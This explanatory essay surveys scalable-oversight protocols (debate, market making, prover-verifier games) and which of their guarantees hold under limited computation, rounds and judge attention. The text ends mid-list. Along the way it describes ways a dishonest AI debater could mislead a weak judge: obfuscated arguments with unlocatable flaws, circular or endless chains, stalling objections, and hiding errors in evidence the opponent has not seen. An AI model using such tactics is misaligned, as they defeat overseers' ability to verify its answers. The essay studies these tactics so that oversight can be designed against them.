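# Debate, market making and prover-verifier games under realistic limits: which oversight guarantees survive

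## Three oversight proposals and what they promise

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system on work that its supervisor cannot fully check. The problem arises because a person, or a program that imitates a person's ratings, scores what the system produces, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. This works as long as the judge can tell good work from work that only looks good. In *Writeup*, a summary of research at OpenAI in late 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues compare the situation to a layperson who hires a physicist and pays according to how good the answers look. The physicist then has little incentive to be right where the layperson would miss an error. The same would be true of an AI with superhuman knowledge of physics that was trained on laypeople's ratings.

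Several proposals are meant to fix the incentive by turning the AI's interaction with the judge into a game. The judge still cannot do the work alone, but the rules are designed to make informing the judge truthfully the AI's best strategy.

Debate has the most theory behind it of the three proposals. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) describe a zero-sum game in which two AIs see the same question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the one who said the most true and useful things. In their example, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge hears only the line of argument that decides the choice, not a full comparison of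 the two places. After training, the developer can skip the debate and take the answer, on the theory that an AI that kept losing with false answers has learned to give true ones. The proposal depends on their central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say that only experiment can settle whether this holds in a given setting.

Market making replaces one of the debaters with a forecaster. In *AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020), one AI predicts what the judge will finally believe, and another is rewarded for arguments that move the judge's belief away from the prediction. This continues until the predictions stop changing. Hubinger compares the forecast to the price in a prediction market whose traders can influence the event they bet on. If the price holds steady although anyone could profit by shifting it, then probably nothing they could do would shift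 it much. Likewise, a settled forecast would match the judge's opinion after hearing every argument that could sway it. The developer then keeps the forecaster to answer questions. Because the forecaster predicts the judge's belief, the scheme promises true answers only if true arguments end up persuading the judge more than false ones, and Hubinger concedes that they may not. Both AIs must also be myopic, meaning that each maximizes the reward of the present step and ignores later ones. An arguing AI that looked ahead could release its information in small pieces and collect a reward for each.

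In a prover-verifier game, the judge is a learner too. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) pairs a strong prover, which sends a message about a yes-or-no question, with a weak verifier, which answers it. The verifier is rewarded for answering correctly, while the prover is rewarded for a "yes" whether or not it is correct. In one task, the verifier must decide whether an image contains a blue plus sign. The prover learns to send coordinates, and the verifier learns to check that spot and accept only if it finds a plus there. Ideally, the two settle on a convention for arguing that stays reliable even though the prover has an incentive to abuse it. The game has a smaller reach than debate. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) places it at NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have a short proof that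 a computer can check quickly, and places debate at PSPACE, a class that contains NP.

### A debate about a sum

Suppose a company wants the total of 1,024 invoices. Two AIs, Alice and Bob, have read them all. The judge can only look up one invoice and add two numbers. The true total is $51,300. Alice claims $51,400, and Bob objects.

Alice must now give one figure for the first 512 invoices and another for the last 512. The judge adds the two figures. If they do not add up to $51,400, Alice loses immediately. If they do, at least one of them is false, because two true figures would add up to the true total. Bob names the half he disputes, and the next round splits that half in the same way.

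| Round | Alice's figure, first half | Alice's figure, second half | Bob disputes invoices | Their true sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25,900 | 25,500 | 1–512 | 25,800 |
| 2 | 12,700 | 13,200 | 257–512 | 13,100 |
| 3 | 6,500 | 6,700 | 385–512 | 6,600 |
| 4 | 3,500 | 3,200 | 385–448 | 3,400 |
| 5 | 1,850 | 1,650 | 385–416 | 1,750 |
| 6 | 1,000 | 850 | 385–400 | 900 |
| 7 | 560 | 440 | 385–392 | 460 |
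| 8 | 210 | 350 | 389–392 | 250 |
| 9 | 230 | 120 | 389–390 | 130 |
| 10 | 160 | 70 | 389 | 60 |

Halving 1,024 invoices ten times leaves one. The judge looks up invoice 389, finds $60 where Alice said $160, and declares Bob the winner. The judge has done ten additions and one lookup, while adding up the whole pile would have taken 1,023 additions.

Alice could have moved the error somewhere else, split it between the two halves, or offset a large overstatement in one half with an understatement in the other. None of this would have helped her, because if the figure for a block is false, the figure for at least one of its halves must also be false. If she had told the truth from the start, every figure would have been right, and Bob would have lost wherever he pointed. Irving and colleagues use the same method to count the prime numbers in an enormous range. The judge adds and subtracts along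 the way and tests a single number for primality at the end.

### The 2018 theorem

The halving trick is a special case of a much more general result. Irving and colleagues prove that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play, over polynomially many statements, yields the right answer. A polynomial quantity grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube, whereas an exponential quantity might double with every added symbol.

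PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The unlimited time matters because a computer can reuse memory. For example, a counter of 300 binary digits fits on a page and can step through 2³⁰⁰ values. So the class includes working out who wins a turn-limited game of Go under perfect play, and how a simulated physical system will look after exponentially many steps, as long as the description of its state stays short.

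The proof goes up a ladder. Let H be the judge, a fast procedure that reads a question q and whatever statements the debaters made, and returns 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no". With no statements, H can decide only the problems that it can solve unaided, the class P. If Alice may supply one statement x, the answer is "yes" when some x makes H accept, and this gives NP. If Bob may reply with y, the answer is "yes" when Alice has an x that survives every possible y. Further rounds lengthen the pattern:

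∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ ∀x₃ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = 1

The symbol ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". Complexity theorists had long known that every PSPACE problem can be written as a formula that alternates between the two polynomially many times. Irving and colleagues read each ∃ as a move by Alice and each ∀ as a move by Bob, which turns the formula into a debate that Alice can win exactly when the answer is "yes".

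The assumption of optimal play is the weak spot. The formula guarantees that a winning first statement exists, but it gives Alice no way to find it. In general she would have to search a tree of replies and counter-replies that grows exponentially with the number of rounds. Irving and colleagues allow the debaters unlimited computing power, so in their model Alice can always complete this search.

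A longer list shows how much depends on this assumption. Suppose a short rule generates 2³⁰⁰ entries, so that the judge can still compute any single one. The debate then needs only 300 rounds, and the judge still does one addition in each. But unless the rule allows a shortcut, an honest Alice must add up more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe before she can make her first claim, and an honest Bob must do the same to know which half to dispute. A lying Alice only has to invent figures that add up. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) criticise the original framework mainly because its honest strategy has to simulate AI systems for an exponential number of steps. They add that the older theory leaves open whether the liar gains an advantage once both sides have limited computing power. Some newer work still gives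 the debaters unlimited computing power, including *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), which studies how little of a debate the judge needs to read.

Irving and colleagues call the complexity argument an analogy and do not expect trainable systems to handle all of PSPACE. They conclude from the analogy that the judge's weakness need not be the bottleneck, which seems a fair reading.

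### Completeness and soundness

A guarantee like this has two parts. Completeness means an honest player defending a true claim can win. Soundness means an opponent, or a careful enough verifier, can beat any player who defends a false claim.

A prover can support the claim that 3,599 is not prime by sending the number 59. The verifier divides 3,599 by 59, gets exactly 61, and accepts. The scheme is complete because every composite number has a divisor, other than 1 and itself, that the prover can send. It is sound because a prime such as 3,607 has no such divisor, so no message can make the verifier accept the claim that it is not prime. A useful scheme needs both properties, because a verifier could be complete just by accepting every claim, or sound just by rejecting every claim.

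Practical versions allow some error. Hammond and Adam-Day let the verifier reject a true claim with probability at most ε_c and accept a false one with probability at most ε_s, and they require ε_c + ε_s < 1. A verifier that ignores the evidence and accepts at random, with any fixed probability, has error rates that sum to exactly 1, so this requirement rules it out.

For debate, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras specify an honest strategy for each side. If the claim is true, Alice's honest strategy must win with some probability above one half against every possible Bob, including a Bob with unlimited computing power. If it is false, Bob's honest strategy must keep every possible Alice's probability of winning below one half. The invoice debate meets this standard with probabilities of 1 and 0.

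All these definitions assume that the judge gets the final simple check right. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) drops that assumption for a human verifier in conversation with a language model. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the human makes a mistake in carrying out the check. Both rates must be supplied for each application.

### Which equilibrium the players reach

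Completeness and soundness concern what players can do. Training moves players toward strategies with higher payoffs, so we also need to know where that process settles. Game theorists have several answers, and a small game shows how they differ. The verifier can skim or check a piece of work, and the prover can be careless or careful. Each cell lists the verifier's payoff first.

| | Careless prover | Careful prover |
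|---|---|---|
| Verifier skims | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Verifier checks | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Skimming saves the verifier one unit of effort whatever the prover does, so it is always the verifier's best choice (a dominant strategy). A prover who expects skimming does best to be careless. Skimming and carelessness therefore form a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, and both receive a payoff of 1.

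If the verifier moves first and makes a visible, binding commitment to check, careful work becomes the prover's best reply, and the verifier's payoff rises to 2. This outcome is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader commits and a follower replies knowing the commitment. The verifier could do better still by committing to random spot checks. Checking slightly more than half the time keeps the prover careful and raises the verifier's payoff to nearly 2.5. If the prover leads instead, nothing improves, because the verifier will skim in any case and a prover who knows this stays careless.

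In a zero-sum game, the order matters much less. Conitzer (2017) points out in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* that committing to the best randomized strategy in such a game neither helps nor hurts. Debate is zero-sum, and its idealized form has an even stronger property. In the invoice debate, Alice wins by stating the true total, whatever Bob does, so honesty is a dominant strategy for her. She also never lies in a Nash equilibrium, because Bob would have a winning reply to the lie.

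In the prover-verifier game, the two players want the same thing when the true answer is "yes" and opposite things when it is "no", so the game is not zero-sum. Anil and colleagues analyzed eight versions, which differ in who commits first and in when the players learn the question. Reaching an equilibrium guarantees a complete and sound protocol in only two of them, and in both the verifier commits first, before it sees the question. When the players choose simultaneously, a good protocol is a Nash equilibrium, but so is a useless one in which the verifier ignores all messages and the prover sends anything at all, because neither player can fix this alone. When the prover commits first, its best strategy is to send uninformative messages.

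If training settles at all, it tends to settle at an equilibrium, where the players' incentives balance, and the developer does not get to pick which one. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, therefore count a debate protocol as a success only if the answering AI is right on almost all questions in every equilibrium. The developer has some control over who leads, for example by holding one network fixed while the other trains to its best reply. In their protocol the answering AI has to lead, because the proof builds its opponent by running the answering AI repeatedly against itself, which works only once the answering AI's strategy is fixed.

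Safety arguments have the same dependence. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how a developer might argue that an AI research agent is safe to use inside a company. The developer would have to show that training came close to a global equilibrium of the debate game, and separately that the agent rarely makes mistakes in such equilibria. A theorem about one kind of equilibrium is therefore of little use to the developer if training reaches a different kind.

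### Four frictions

Real debaters and judges face limits, or frictions, that the idealized argument leaves out. The invoice debate shows how each of the four most important frictions causes problems.

Without arbitrary computing power, Bob may know from the company's bank balance that Alice's total is wrong but lack the time to add up either half. He then has to guess which half contains the error, and if he guesses wrong, the debate moves to a half where all of Alice's figures are correct. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano call this the problem of obfuscated arguments, in which a flaw exists but neither side can feasibly locate it. Buhl and colleagues therefore separately require that honesty remain the equilibrium for debaters with realistic computing limits.

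In the theorem, participation takes no effort, so Bob objects whenever an objection would win. But if adding up half the invoices takes more effort than his expected gain is worth, his best reply is to stay silent, and the false total stands. An AI in a market-making scheme faces the same trade-off when it has to spend effort to find a persuasive argument, and the verifier in the small game above skimmed for the same reason.

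Debate assumes that both debaters see all the evidence. Oversight starts from the debaters knowing more than the judge, which does no harm as long as the judge can inspect the last disputed item. Irving and colleagues give the limiting case, where nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the coin stays hidden. A different problem arises when one debater has seen evidence the other hasn't. If only Alice has seen invoices 513 to 1,024, she can put her error there, and Bob has no grounds for disputing one figure over another.

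If the number of rounds is fixed, the debate may end too early. Ten rounds narrow the invoice dispute to one invoice, but six leave a block of sixteen, and a judge who can add only two numbers cannot determine who is right about the block.

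## Debates of limited length and judges with limited time

The invoice dispute can still be resolved within a limit of six rounds if Alice cuts each block into more than two pieces. If she gives 32 figures at a time, two rounds are enough. Bob picks one block of 32 invoices and then one invoice within it. This shorter debate requires the judge to do 62 additions instead of ten.

This tradeoff gets much worse on long lists. Halving the list of 2³⁰⁰ entries down to one takes 300 rounds. To finish in ten, Alice would have to cut every block into 2³⁰ pieces, giving the judge more than a billion figures per round. In general, if numbering the entries takes n binary digits, a debate of k rounds needs about 2^(n/k) figures per round, which grows exponentially with n for any fixed k. A cleverer protocol probably wouldn't help. If some fixed number of rounds were enough for exact counting, then beyond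 a certain point extra rounds would add nothing to what fixed-length debates can decide, and most complexity theorists think this unlikely.

### Fixed rounds and the polynomial hierarchy

The 2018 theorem lets the number of statements grow with the length of the question. Irving and colleagues point out that if the designer instead fixes the number at k, optimal play decides only the problems at level k of the polynomial hierarchy. P and NP are levels 0 and 1, and level 2 adds a single reply from Bob.

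For example, suppose we ask whether a given circuit (a network of simple logic gates) could be made smaller without changing what it computes. Alice shows a smaller circuit. Bob looks for an input on which the two circuits give different outputs, and the judge runs both circuits on it. Two statements settle the question, however large the circuit is. In Go, by contrast, the number of moves in a game grows with the size of the board. PSPACE contains every level of the polynomial hierarchy, and most complexity theorists believe that it also contains problems outside all of them.

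A fixed limit can also make the verdict depend on where the limit falls. In the vacation example, a judge who stops after two statements picks Bali, after three Alaska, and after four Bali again. Irving and colleagues therefore end the debate when one debater resigns, having nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind, rather than when the judge feels ready to decide. Experiments so far have found that rebuttals add little, so the practical loss may be smaller than the theory suggests.

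### How much the judge has to read

Limiting the number of rounds doesn't limit the judge's work, because Alice could write a book-length argument in a single turn. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead define the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no problem as the smallest number of bits the judge must read to decide every case correctly when the honest side plays well. The judge can choose each bit from the input or the transcript, based on the bits already read, and the transcript's length doesn't count toward the total.

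Their main tool is a step they call cross-examination. (Barnes and Christiano use the same word for questioning an earlier copy of the opponent.) Suppose a known circuit computes the answer, and Alice claims its output is 0. She writes down the value of every gate. Bob then names one gate whose value does not follow from its inputs, or the output gate if Alice wrote 1 there. The judge reads the number of the gate Bob named, Alice's value for it and her values for its two inputs, and checks whether these values obey the gate's rule.

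If the true output is 1, Alice cannot write 0 at the end without breaking a rule somewhere, because obeying every rule leads to 1. If the true output is 0, she can write down the real values and Bob has nothing to point to. Reading the gate's number takes log(size) bits, where size is the number of gates and the logarithm is to base 2. Reading the three values takes three more. This gives the bound:

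debate query complexity ≤ log(size) + 3

Suppose a circuit has 2²⁰ (1,048,576) gates, and Bob names gate 700,001, which should output 1 only if both its inputs are 1. Alice has written 1 and 0 for the inputs and 1 for the output, so she loses. The judge has read 20 bits from Bob, which identify the gate, and three from Alice, which give its inputs and output.

| | Work in the debate |
|---|---|
| Judge | Reads 23 bits and checks one gate |
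| Alice | Computes and writes 1,048,576 values |
| Bob | Checks up to 1,048,576 gates and writes 20 bits |

The debaters can instead keep the transcript short by starting at the output and taking turns choosing which wire to follow back, until they reach a single bit of the input. The judge then reads one bit per layer of the circuit, plus the input bit. If the 2²⁰ gates form 1,024 layers, the judge reads 1,025 bits instead of 23, but the debaters don't have to write out a million values.

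Brown-Cohen and colleagues then apply cross-examination to the judge's own reasoning. In any debate where the judge would need a circuit of m gates to work out the verdict, Alice writes out every step of that computation after the debate ends, and Bob points to a wrong one. The judge then needs to read only log(m) + 3 bits. For a problem in PSPACE, m is polynomial in the input length n, so O(log n) bits suffice.

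The converse also holds. A judge who reads at most ℓ bits could read at most 2^ℓ different positions in the transcript, counted across every path the reading might take. If ℓ is a constant times log n, that number is polynomial, and the debaters can drop the rest of the transcript. The problems that debate can decide with O(log n) bits of reading are therefore exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a polynomial-length hint that depends only on the input's length. The same counting shows that a judge needs to read at least log n bits whenever the answer can depend on every bit of the input. Choosing at random what to read, and accepting an error rate of up to one third, can lower this minimum by at most three bits.

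Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a million-bit input, which they say takes about 20 queries regardless of how complex the problem is, but 20 is the lower bound. The upper bound depends on how much computation the original judge needed. It is about 43 bits with n² gates and about 63 with n³, which are still very small numbers. It will also be hard to find an efficiently solvable problem that provably needs many more than log n bits. Proving that a problem needs log n + 6 bits would imply that it requires circuits of at least 8n gates, and the best such bound they cite is about 5n.

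Only the judge benefits from this saving. Debaters with a computer can evaluate a circuit of a million gates almost instantly, but they could not sum the list of 2³⁰⁰ entries, which they would have to do before the judge could read anything. The judge also needs to know how the circuit is wired, and a person deciding where to go on vacation has no such description of the decision. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' open problems include debaters with limited computing power, opaque judges such as language models, and testing whether real debates show the same savings. Counting the bits a judge reads also doesn't measure how hard each one is to understand, and because the verdict depends on so few bits, misreading one can reverse it.

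### When the judge can take in only a few facts

A judge can decide after 23 bits only because Alice has committed to a million values, any of which Bob can attack. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) studies debates in which debaters can only present facts. In its "feature debate", the world is a list of features, each a number from 0 to 1, and the correct answer to the question is also a number from 0 to 1 that depends on them. Both debaters know every feature. Each states an answer, and then they take turns revealing features until each has revealed N. They have no reason to lie about a feature, because the judge can check any feature they reveal and penalize a lie.

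The judge starts with accurate beliefs about how likely each possible world is, then updates them correctly on the revealed features to estimate the quantity. The debater whose answer is closer to that estimate wins. The judge's one mistake is to treat the features as if they had come up by chance, when the debaters chose them.

If the answer depends on at most N features, the honest debater wins because they can reveal them all. With N + 1 relevant features, the worst-case error can be 1, the largest possible, and the average error is 1/2 for some questions.

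Suppose the question is whether eleven inspection scores are all perfect, and each debater can reveal ten scores. All eleven are in fact perfect. If a score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the judge gives a perfect score a probability of zero. Even after seeing ten perfect scores, the judge is certain that the eleventh falls short, so the debater arguing for "no" wins by not revealing the remaining score. Both debaters can foresee this verdict, so both do best to answer "no" from the start, and nobody argues for the correct answer. Kovařík and Carey call questions like this unfair, because one side needs a longer argument than the other.

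On other questions, the judge's belief can change sharply until the end. Suppose the question is whether an odd number of eleven coins landed heads. If the coins are fair, the judge's estimate stays at 1/2 until the last coin is revealed, so the best answer for both debaters is 1/2, although the truth is 0 or 1. Now suppose each coin had only a 1% chance of landing heads, but all eleven did. The judge starts out 10% confident that the number is odd. The first revealed coin raises this to 91%, the second lowers it to 8%, and the third raises it to 93%. The judge is confident the whole time and sides with whoever spoke last.

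A dishonest debater can also stall by raising a serious problem that has a fix. The judge's belief in the true answer falls sharply, and the honest debater has to use a turn to reveal the fix, or k turns if the fix has k parts. The passport objection to Bali is an example in which the fix takes only one statement.

Kovařík and Carey suggest swapping the debaters' speaking order and treating a large change in the result as a warning sign. In a feature debate, if the judge's final estimate under optimal play differs by δ depending on who speaks last, the error is at least δ/2. But a debate can pass this test and still give a badly wrong answer, as in the examples of the inspection scores and the fair coins, where swapping the order makes no difference.

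Short debates do better when the facts are independent pieces of evidence. The judge's belief, measured in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), is then the starting value plus the strength of each revealed fact. Each side presents its strongest facts, speaking order doesn't matter, and the remaining error depends on the difference between what the two sides had no time to present. The judge can sometimes stop early. Suppose the log-odds stand at +3 for "yes" and the debater arguing for "no" has five turns left. If that debater has been presenting the strongest facts first and the latest had a strength of 0.5, the remaining five can lower the log-odds by at most 2.5, which is too little to change the verdict.

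Limited-length debates also do well when each feature can matter at most half as much as the one before it. Kovařík and Carey show that even if each argument reveals only one binary digit of a feature, the error after N rounds is at most L/2^⌊√N⌋, where L limits how much the answer can vary and ⌊√N⌋ is the square root of N rounded down. After 100 rounds, the error is less than a thousandth of L.

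The invoice debate would fail under the rules of a feature debate, because the total depends on 1,024 invoices and the debate lasts only ten rounds. It works because Alice can state subtotals, which the judge accepts unless Bob disputes them. In ten rounds, the same method would also settle whether an odd number of 1,024 coins landed heads. Kovařík and Carey left such higher-level claims out of their model for simplicity, but they say these claims seem critical to the success of debate. Their negative results are therefore most relevant to debates in which the two sides trade facts without making claims that the other side can break down.

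In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Demski (2020) questions how much a judge should trust an undisputed claim. Demski finds it strange to ask a human judge to accept claims about enormous computations on the assumption that at least one debater is honest. In Demski's analysis, a judge who instead weighs each claim on its merits can decide only problems in NP.

### Circular arguments and paying to continue

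Trusting claims that nobody has refuted leaves room for circular arguments. The discussion under *AI safety via market making* gives the example of a debater who defends the false claim that 8 − 5 = 2 by claiming that 2 + 5 = 8, and then defends that by claiming that 8 − 5 = 2. These equations stand in for much longer ones, where the judge can check that each follows from the other but cannot check either one directly. In a debate, the opponent can point out the repetition, because the transcript shows the whole chain of claims. But if the circle is longer than the debate, the transcript ends before anything repeats. One commenter hoped that such debates would end in a draw, or that the circular debater would lose to an opponent who warned early that there was too little time to settle the question. The commenter also expected most questions people care about to need only short debates.

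Barnes and Christiano describe a related problem from their work with human debaters. If the debater who picks the next point to examine is chosen at random, a dishonest one can keep returning to the same question, and the debate never reaches anything the judge can check. In their remedy, both debaters say after every round whether they will give up a small part of their score to continue. If neither will, the debate ends. If only one will, that debater chooses where to go next, and if both will, one of them is selected at random to choose.

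Suppose that winning is worth 1 point and each step deducts 0.05. An honest debater whose argument reaches something checkable in three steps loses 0.15, far less than the point for winning. A debater who argues in a circle for ten steps loses 0.5 and gains nothing. The penalty has to be small, however, because even at 0.05, a debater penalized for every step would have no reason to pursue a true argument that took 20 steps or more.

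In the discussion of market making, one commenter proposed such payments and another objected that they seemed to punish the wrong player, since the honest debater would have to pay to expose the circular argument. The reply was that the honest debater doesn't need to expose it, because by default the judge trusts a claim only if both debaters accept it. The honest debater can offer a different answer and decline to pay. If the circular debater also declines, the judge sees two conflicting answers and trusts neither. If the circular debater pays, the money is wasted because the argument never reaches a point that wins.

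The objector then asked how the judge should decide if neither debater pays. The answer was that the judge ignores claims with only circular support, and an honest debater with a good argument will pay to present it. Under this rule, circular support loses to a finite argument and draws with no support. This works if the true answer has an argument that fits within the debate. Otherwise, the judge can hope for a draw at best. Payments can therefore prevent a false win, but they don't let a short debate settle a question that needs a long one.

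Demski tried a different way to discourage debaters from prolonging a debate in the hope of getting the last word. Suppose the debate stops with probability p after each turn. If a convincing but false rebuttal earns 1 point and loses 1 point when the opponent exposes it, its expected value is 1 − (1 − p) = p, so a debater always gains on average by lying. Demski raised the penalty to 2 points, which makes the expected value 1 − 2(1 − p) = 2p − 1. This is negative when p is below one half.

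Rohin Shah objected in the comments that the larger penalty could also lead an honest debater who has spotted a lie to concede rather than expose it, for fear of losing 2 points to a false but convincing reply. Shah also argued that if every argument, even a true one, has a convincing rebuttal, no scoring rule can make honesty the only equilibrium, because nothing in the game distinguishes honest arguments from dishonest ones. Demski later added a note acknowledging that the post gave little reason to prefer the new scoring.

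In Demski's hardest example, one player breaks down 2 + 2 = 4 into small, correct steps. The other claims that 2 + 2 = 5, because 2 + 3 = 6 and 2 + 2 must be one less. Asked to defend 2 + 3 = 6, this player can say that 2 + 4 = 7, and so on without end. Each step follows from the next and the argument never repeats, so the honest player can't show that it is circular. The dishonest player can also refuse to say which of the opponent's steps is wrong, arguing that the mistake might be buried deep in a large argument. Shah answered that the judge should treat this refusal as a bad sign, and that if the problem persisted, the rules could require the players to explore both arguments in parallel, which would take twice the work.

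Shah argues that honesty wins a debate of unlimited length if the honest player speaks first and has a finite argument that the judge can check step by step, because every objection brings the debate closer to a step that settles it. With a limit of N steps, the guarantee holds only if every question has such an argument at most N steps deep, which Shah presumes is false.

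## Hidden flaws: debaters with limited computing power

Shah's guarantee covers an honest player defending a true argument. To defeat a false argument, an honest player must also know which step to challenge. In the 2018 theorem, Bob can always find that step, but he may not be able to with limited computing power.

### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano ran into this problem while testing debate with people. Their debaters argued about physics problems in front of lay judges, who had passed a test of careful reasoning but got at least one easy physics question wrong. The researchers kept changing the rules to block dishonest tricks. Some debaters gave evasive answers, so both sides had to state explicit claims and then examine one of them in the next round. Some also changed what an ambiguous statement meant, so the opponent was allowed to question that debater's teammate, who had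 seen the debate only up to that statement.

One tactic still worked after these changes. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. To do this, the debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. They then assert it, argue that it implies the answer, and repeat this many times.

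A version in formal logic shows why this works. Suppose Alice wants to prove a false statement F. She picks a statement A that neither debater can settle, and claims "A" and "if A, then F", which together prove F. Because F is false, the second claim is false when A is true and true when A is false, since logic counts any "if" statement with a false condition as true. Bob therefore knows that exactly one of the two claims is false, but he can't tell which.

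Alice then splits each claim into two, so that a true claim rests on two true ones and a false claim rests on one true and one false. After ten rounds of splitting, she has 1,024 claims, and the single false one is equally likely to be any of them. At each round, Bob must dispute one half of the remaining claims without being able to check either half.

Barnes and Christiano also give an example with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. The honest debater says it is composite, and supports this with a fast primality test and a proof that the test works. Such tests can show that a number has factors without finding them. The dishonest debater says the number is prime because it has no prime factor below some value X and none above it (other than itself). The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false. But anyone who could reliably tell which claim was false could repeat the question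 with different values of X and find a factor in about a thousand steps.

The dishonest debater can make the same complaint, saying that the primality proof must contain an error. The judge then hears each debater insist that the other's argument has a flaw, though neither can point to one. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would defeat a debate, since the honest debater could explain that checking the proof is much easier than factoring the number, so failing to find an error in the proof is stronger evidence than failing to find a factor. They saw no such obvious difference in their physics arguments.

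An expert can know that an answer is wrong without being able to find the error in the argument for it, because the knowledge often comes from something other than checking the argument. A physicist may recognize the right answer from experience with similar problems, but that experience is little help in checking dozens of small steps that take an unfamiliar approach. The same could happen to an AI that has learned efficient shortcuts from data. One commenter suggested that the honest debater open a second debate about whether the opponent's argument is suspicious in this way. The reply was that the honest debater may have only a feeling that the approach is messy, which is hard to justify to a layperson.

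Irving and others had warned years earlier that optimal play might require too much computation. Barnes and Christiano added that people could often create such situations in ordinary language. As far as they could tell, the tactic worked for every physics question they were studying. But they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws, so their result is better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it would be.

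### One false step in a hundred

Suppose Alice's argument depends on each of its 100 steps. One step is false, but neither debater can tell which. Bob can only choose one at random, so he has a 1% chance of picking the false step, and Alice wins 99% of the time.

The judge has little reason to distrust her, because a true argument would look almost the same. Suppose the judge initially thinks the argument is equally likely to be flawless or to contain one false step, and then checks some steps at random.

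| Steps checked | Chance of finding the false step, if there is one | Confidence that the argument is flawless, if every check passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 50% |
| 10 | 10% | 53% |
| 50 | 50% | 67% |
| 89 | 89% | 90% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% |

To be 90% confident, the judge must check 89 of the 100 steps. Barnes and Christiano point out that a developer who can make that many checks doesn't need a debate, and can have both sides write out their arguments and then check them.

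Letting the debaters state probabilities helps less than it might seem. Barnes and Christiano use a scoring rule that rewards accurate probabilities, so Bob can say that each step is 99% likely to be true and, on average, score higher than Alice, who claims near certainty. But his whole advantage comes from the one debate in 100 that reaches the false step, and the judge has to recognize that the step is false. A judge who gets one step in 100 wrong would reject a random step of the true argument 1% of the time and a random step of the false argument about 2% of the time, a difference that would take many debates to notice. In the honest physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano wrote out, the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident about a single step to favor the honest side, a requirement they thought was probably unreasonable.

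Random checks work much better when an argument can survive a few errors. If an argument has 100 steps and its conclusion fails only when at least ten are false, checking 20 random steps exposes a failed argument about 90% of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for a single flaw, or robust enough that it would take many flaws to make it wrong.

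Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) show in *How to Avoid Debate* that robust computations don't need a second debater. They call a computation robust if its result stays the same when a small fraction ε of the human judgments in it change. In their most efficient protocol, a single AI proves the result to a judge who makes a number of checks proportional to 1/ε, however long the computation is. The protocol relies on cryptography, so it assumes that a cheating AI has limited computing power. They also cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-AI protocol can do this for every computation. If the result depends on every judgment being right, the judge would have to check them all. A second debater is therefore most useful for computations that aren't robust, but only if it can find the one step that is wrong.

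### Writing out the whole computation

Doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2023, ensures that it can. In their example, a researcher writes a plain-language plan for finding out whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The plan is to search for studies, drop any with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomized trials that measure exam performance after at least six weeks, and combine the results statistically. Some of these steps are mechanical, but others, such as deciding whether a study has a clear flaw, require human judgment.

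The theory treats human judgment as an oracle, a black box that answers any question with "yes" or "no". The debaters predict what a person would answer, and only the judge asks a person. In the simplest version, every person would give the same answer, and the debate works like the earlier one about a circuit. Alice carries out the plan and writes down every step, including her prediction for each human judgment. Bob names a step he says is wrong, and the judge checks it, asking a person at most one question.

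To argue honestly, Bob only has to carry out the plan himself and compare his record with Alice's. A false conclusion requires at least one false step, however much computing power Alice has. Since she has written down every step, Bob will find the false one even if he is less clever than she is.

The name refers to the efficiency of both the honest debater and the judge. If carrying out the plan takes T steps, the honest debater needs computing time proportional to at most T log T, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments the judge needs doesn't grow with T.

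Chen and colleagues object that debate assumes two AIs with equal abilities, one of which is truthful. This theorem holds even if the liar is far stronger, but the honest side must still be able to carry out the entire plan and predict every judgment in it. Training must also still produce an honest side.

The method also works when Alice has to come up with the plan herself, but she must then include a justification that people could check, given enough time. The problems this covers correspond to the class MA, a version of NP in which the check may use randomness and occasionally make a mistake. Barnes and Christiano had already concluded in 2020 that if the debaters run in polynomial time, we can trust only conclusions in MA. A reader of their post had proposed that both debaters write out their full arguments at the start and quote from each other's. The reply was that this would work,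 but only for arguments short enough to write down. Doubly-efficient debate has the same limit, but it makes such arguments take little work to judge.

### When people disagree

People often give different answers to the same question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore also treat a human judgment as the answer of a randomly chosen person, which is "yes" with some probability. Alice has to predict this probability. The debate now goes through the plan one step at a time:

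1. Alice states the probability of a "yes" at this step, given what the transcript already contains. For example, she might say that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in a certain study.
2. Each side supplies a random number between 0 and 1, without seeing the other's. They add the two and drop any whole part. If the numbers are 0.62 and 0.81, the sum is 1.43 and the result is 0.43.
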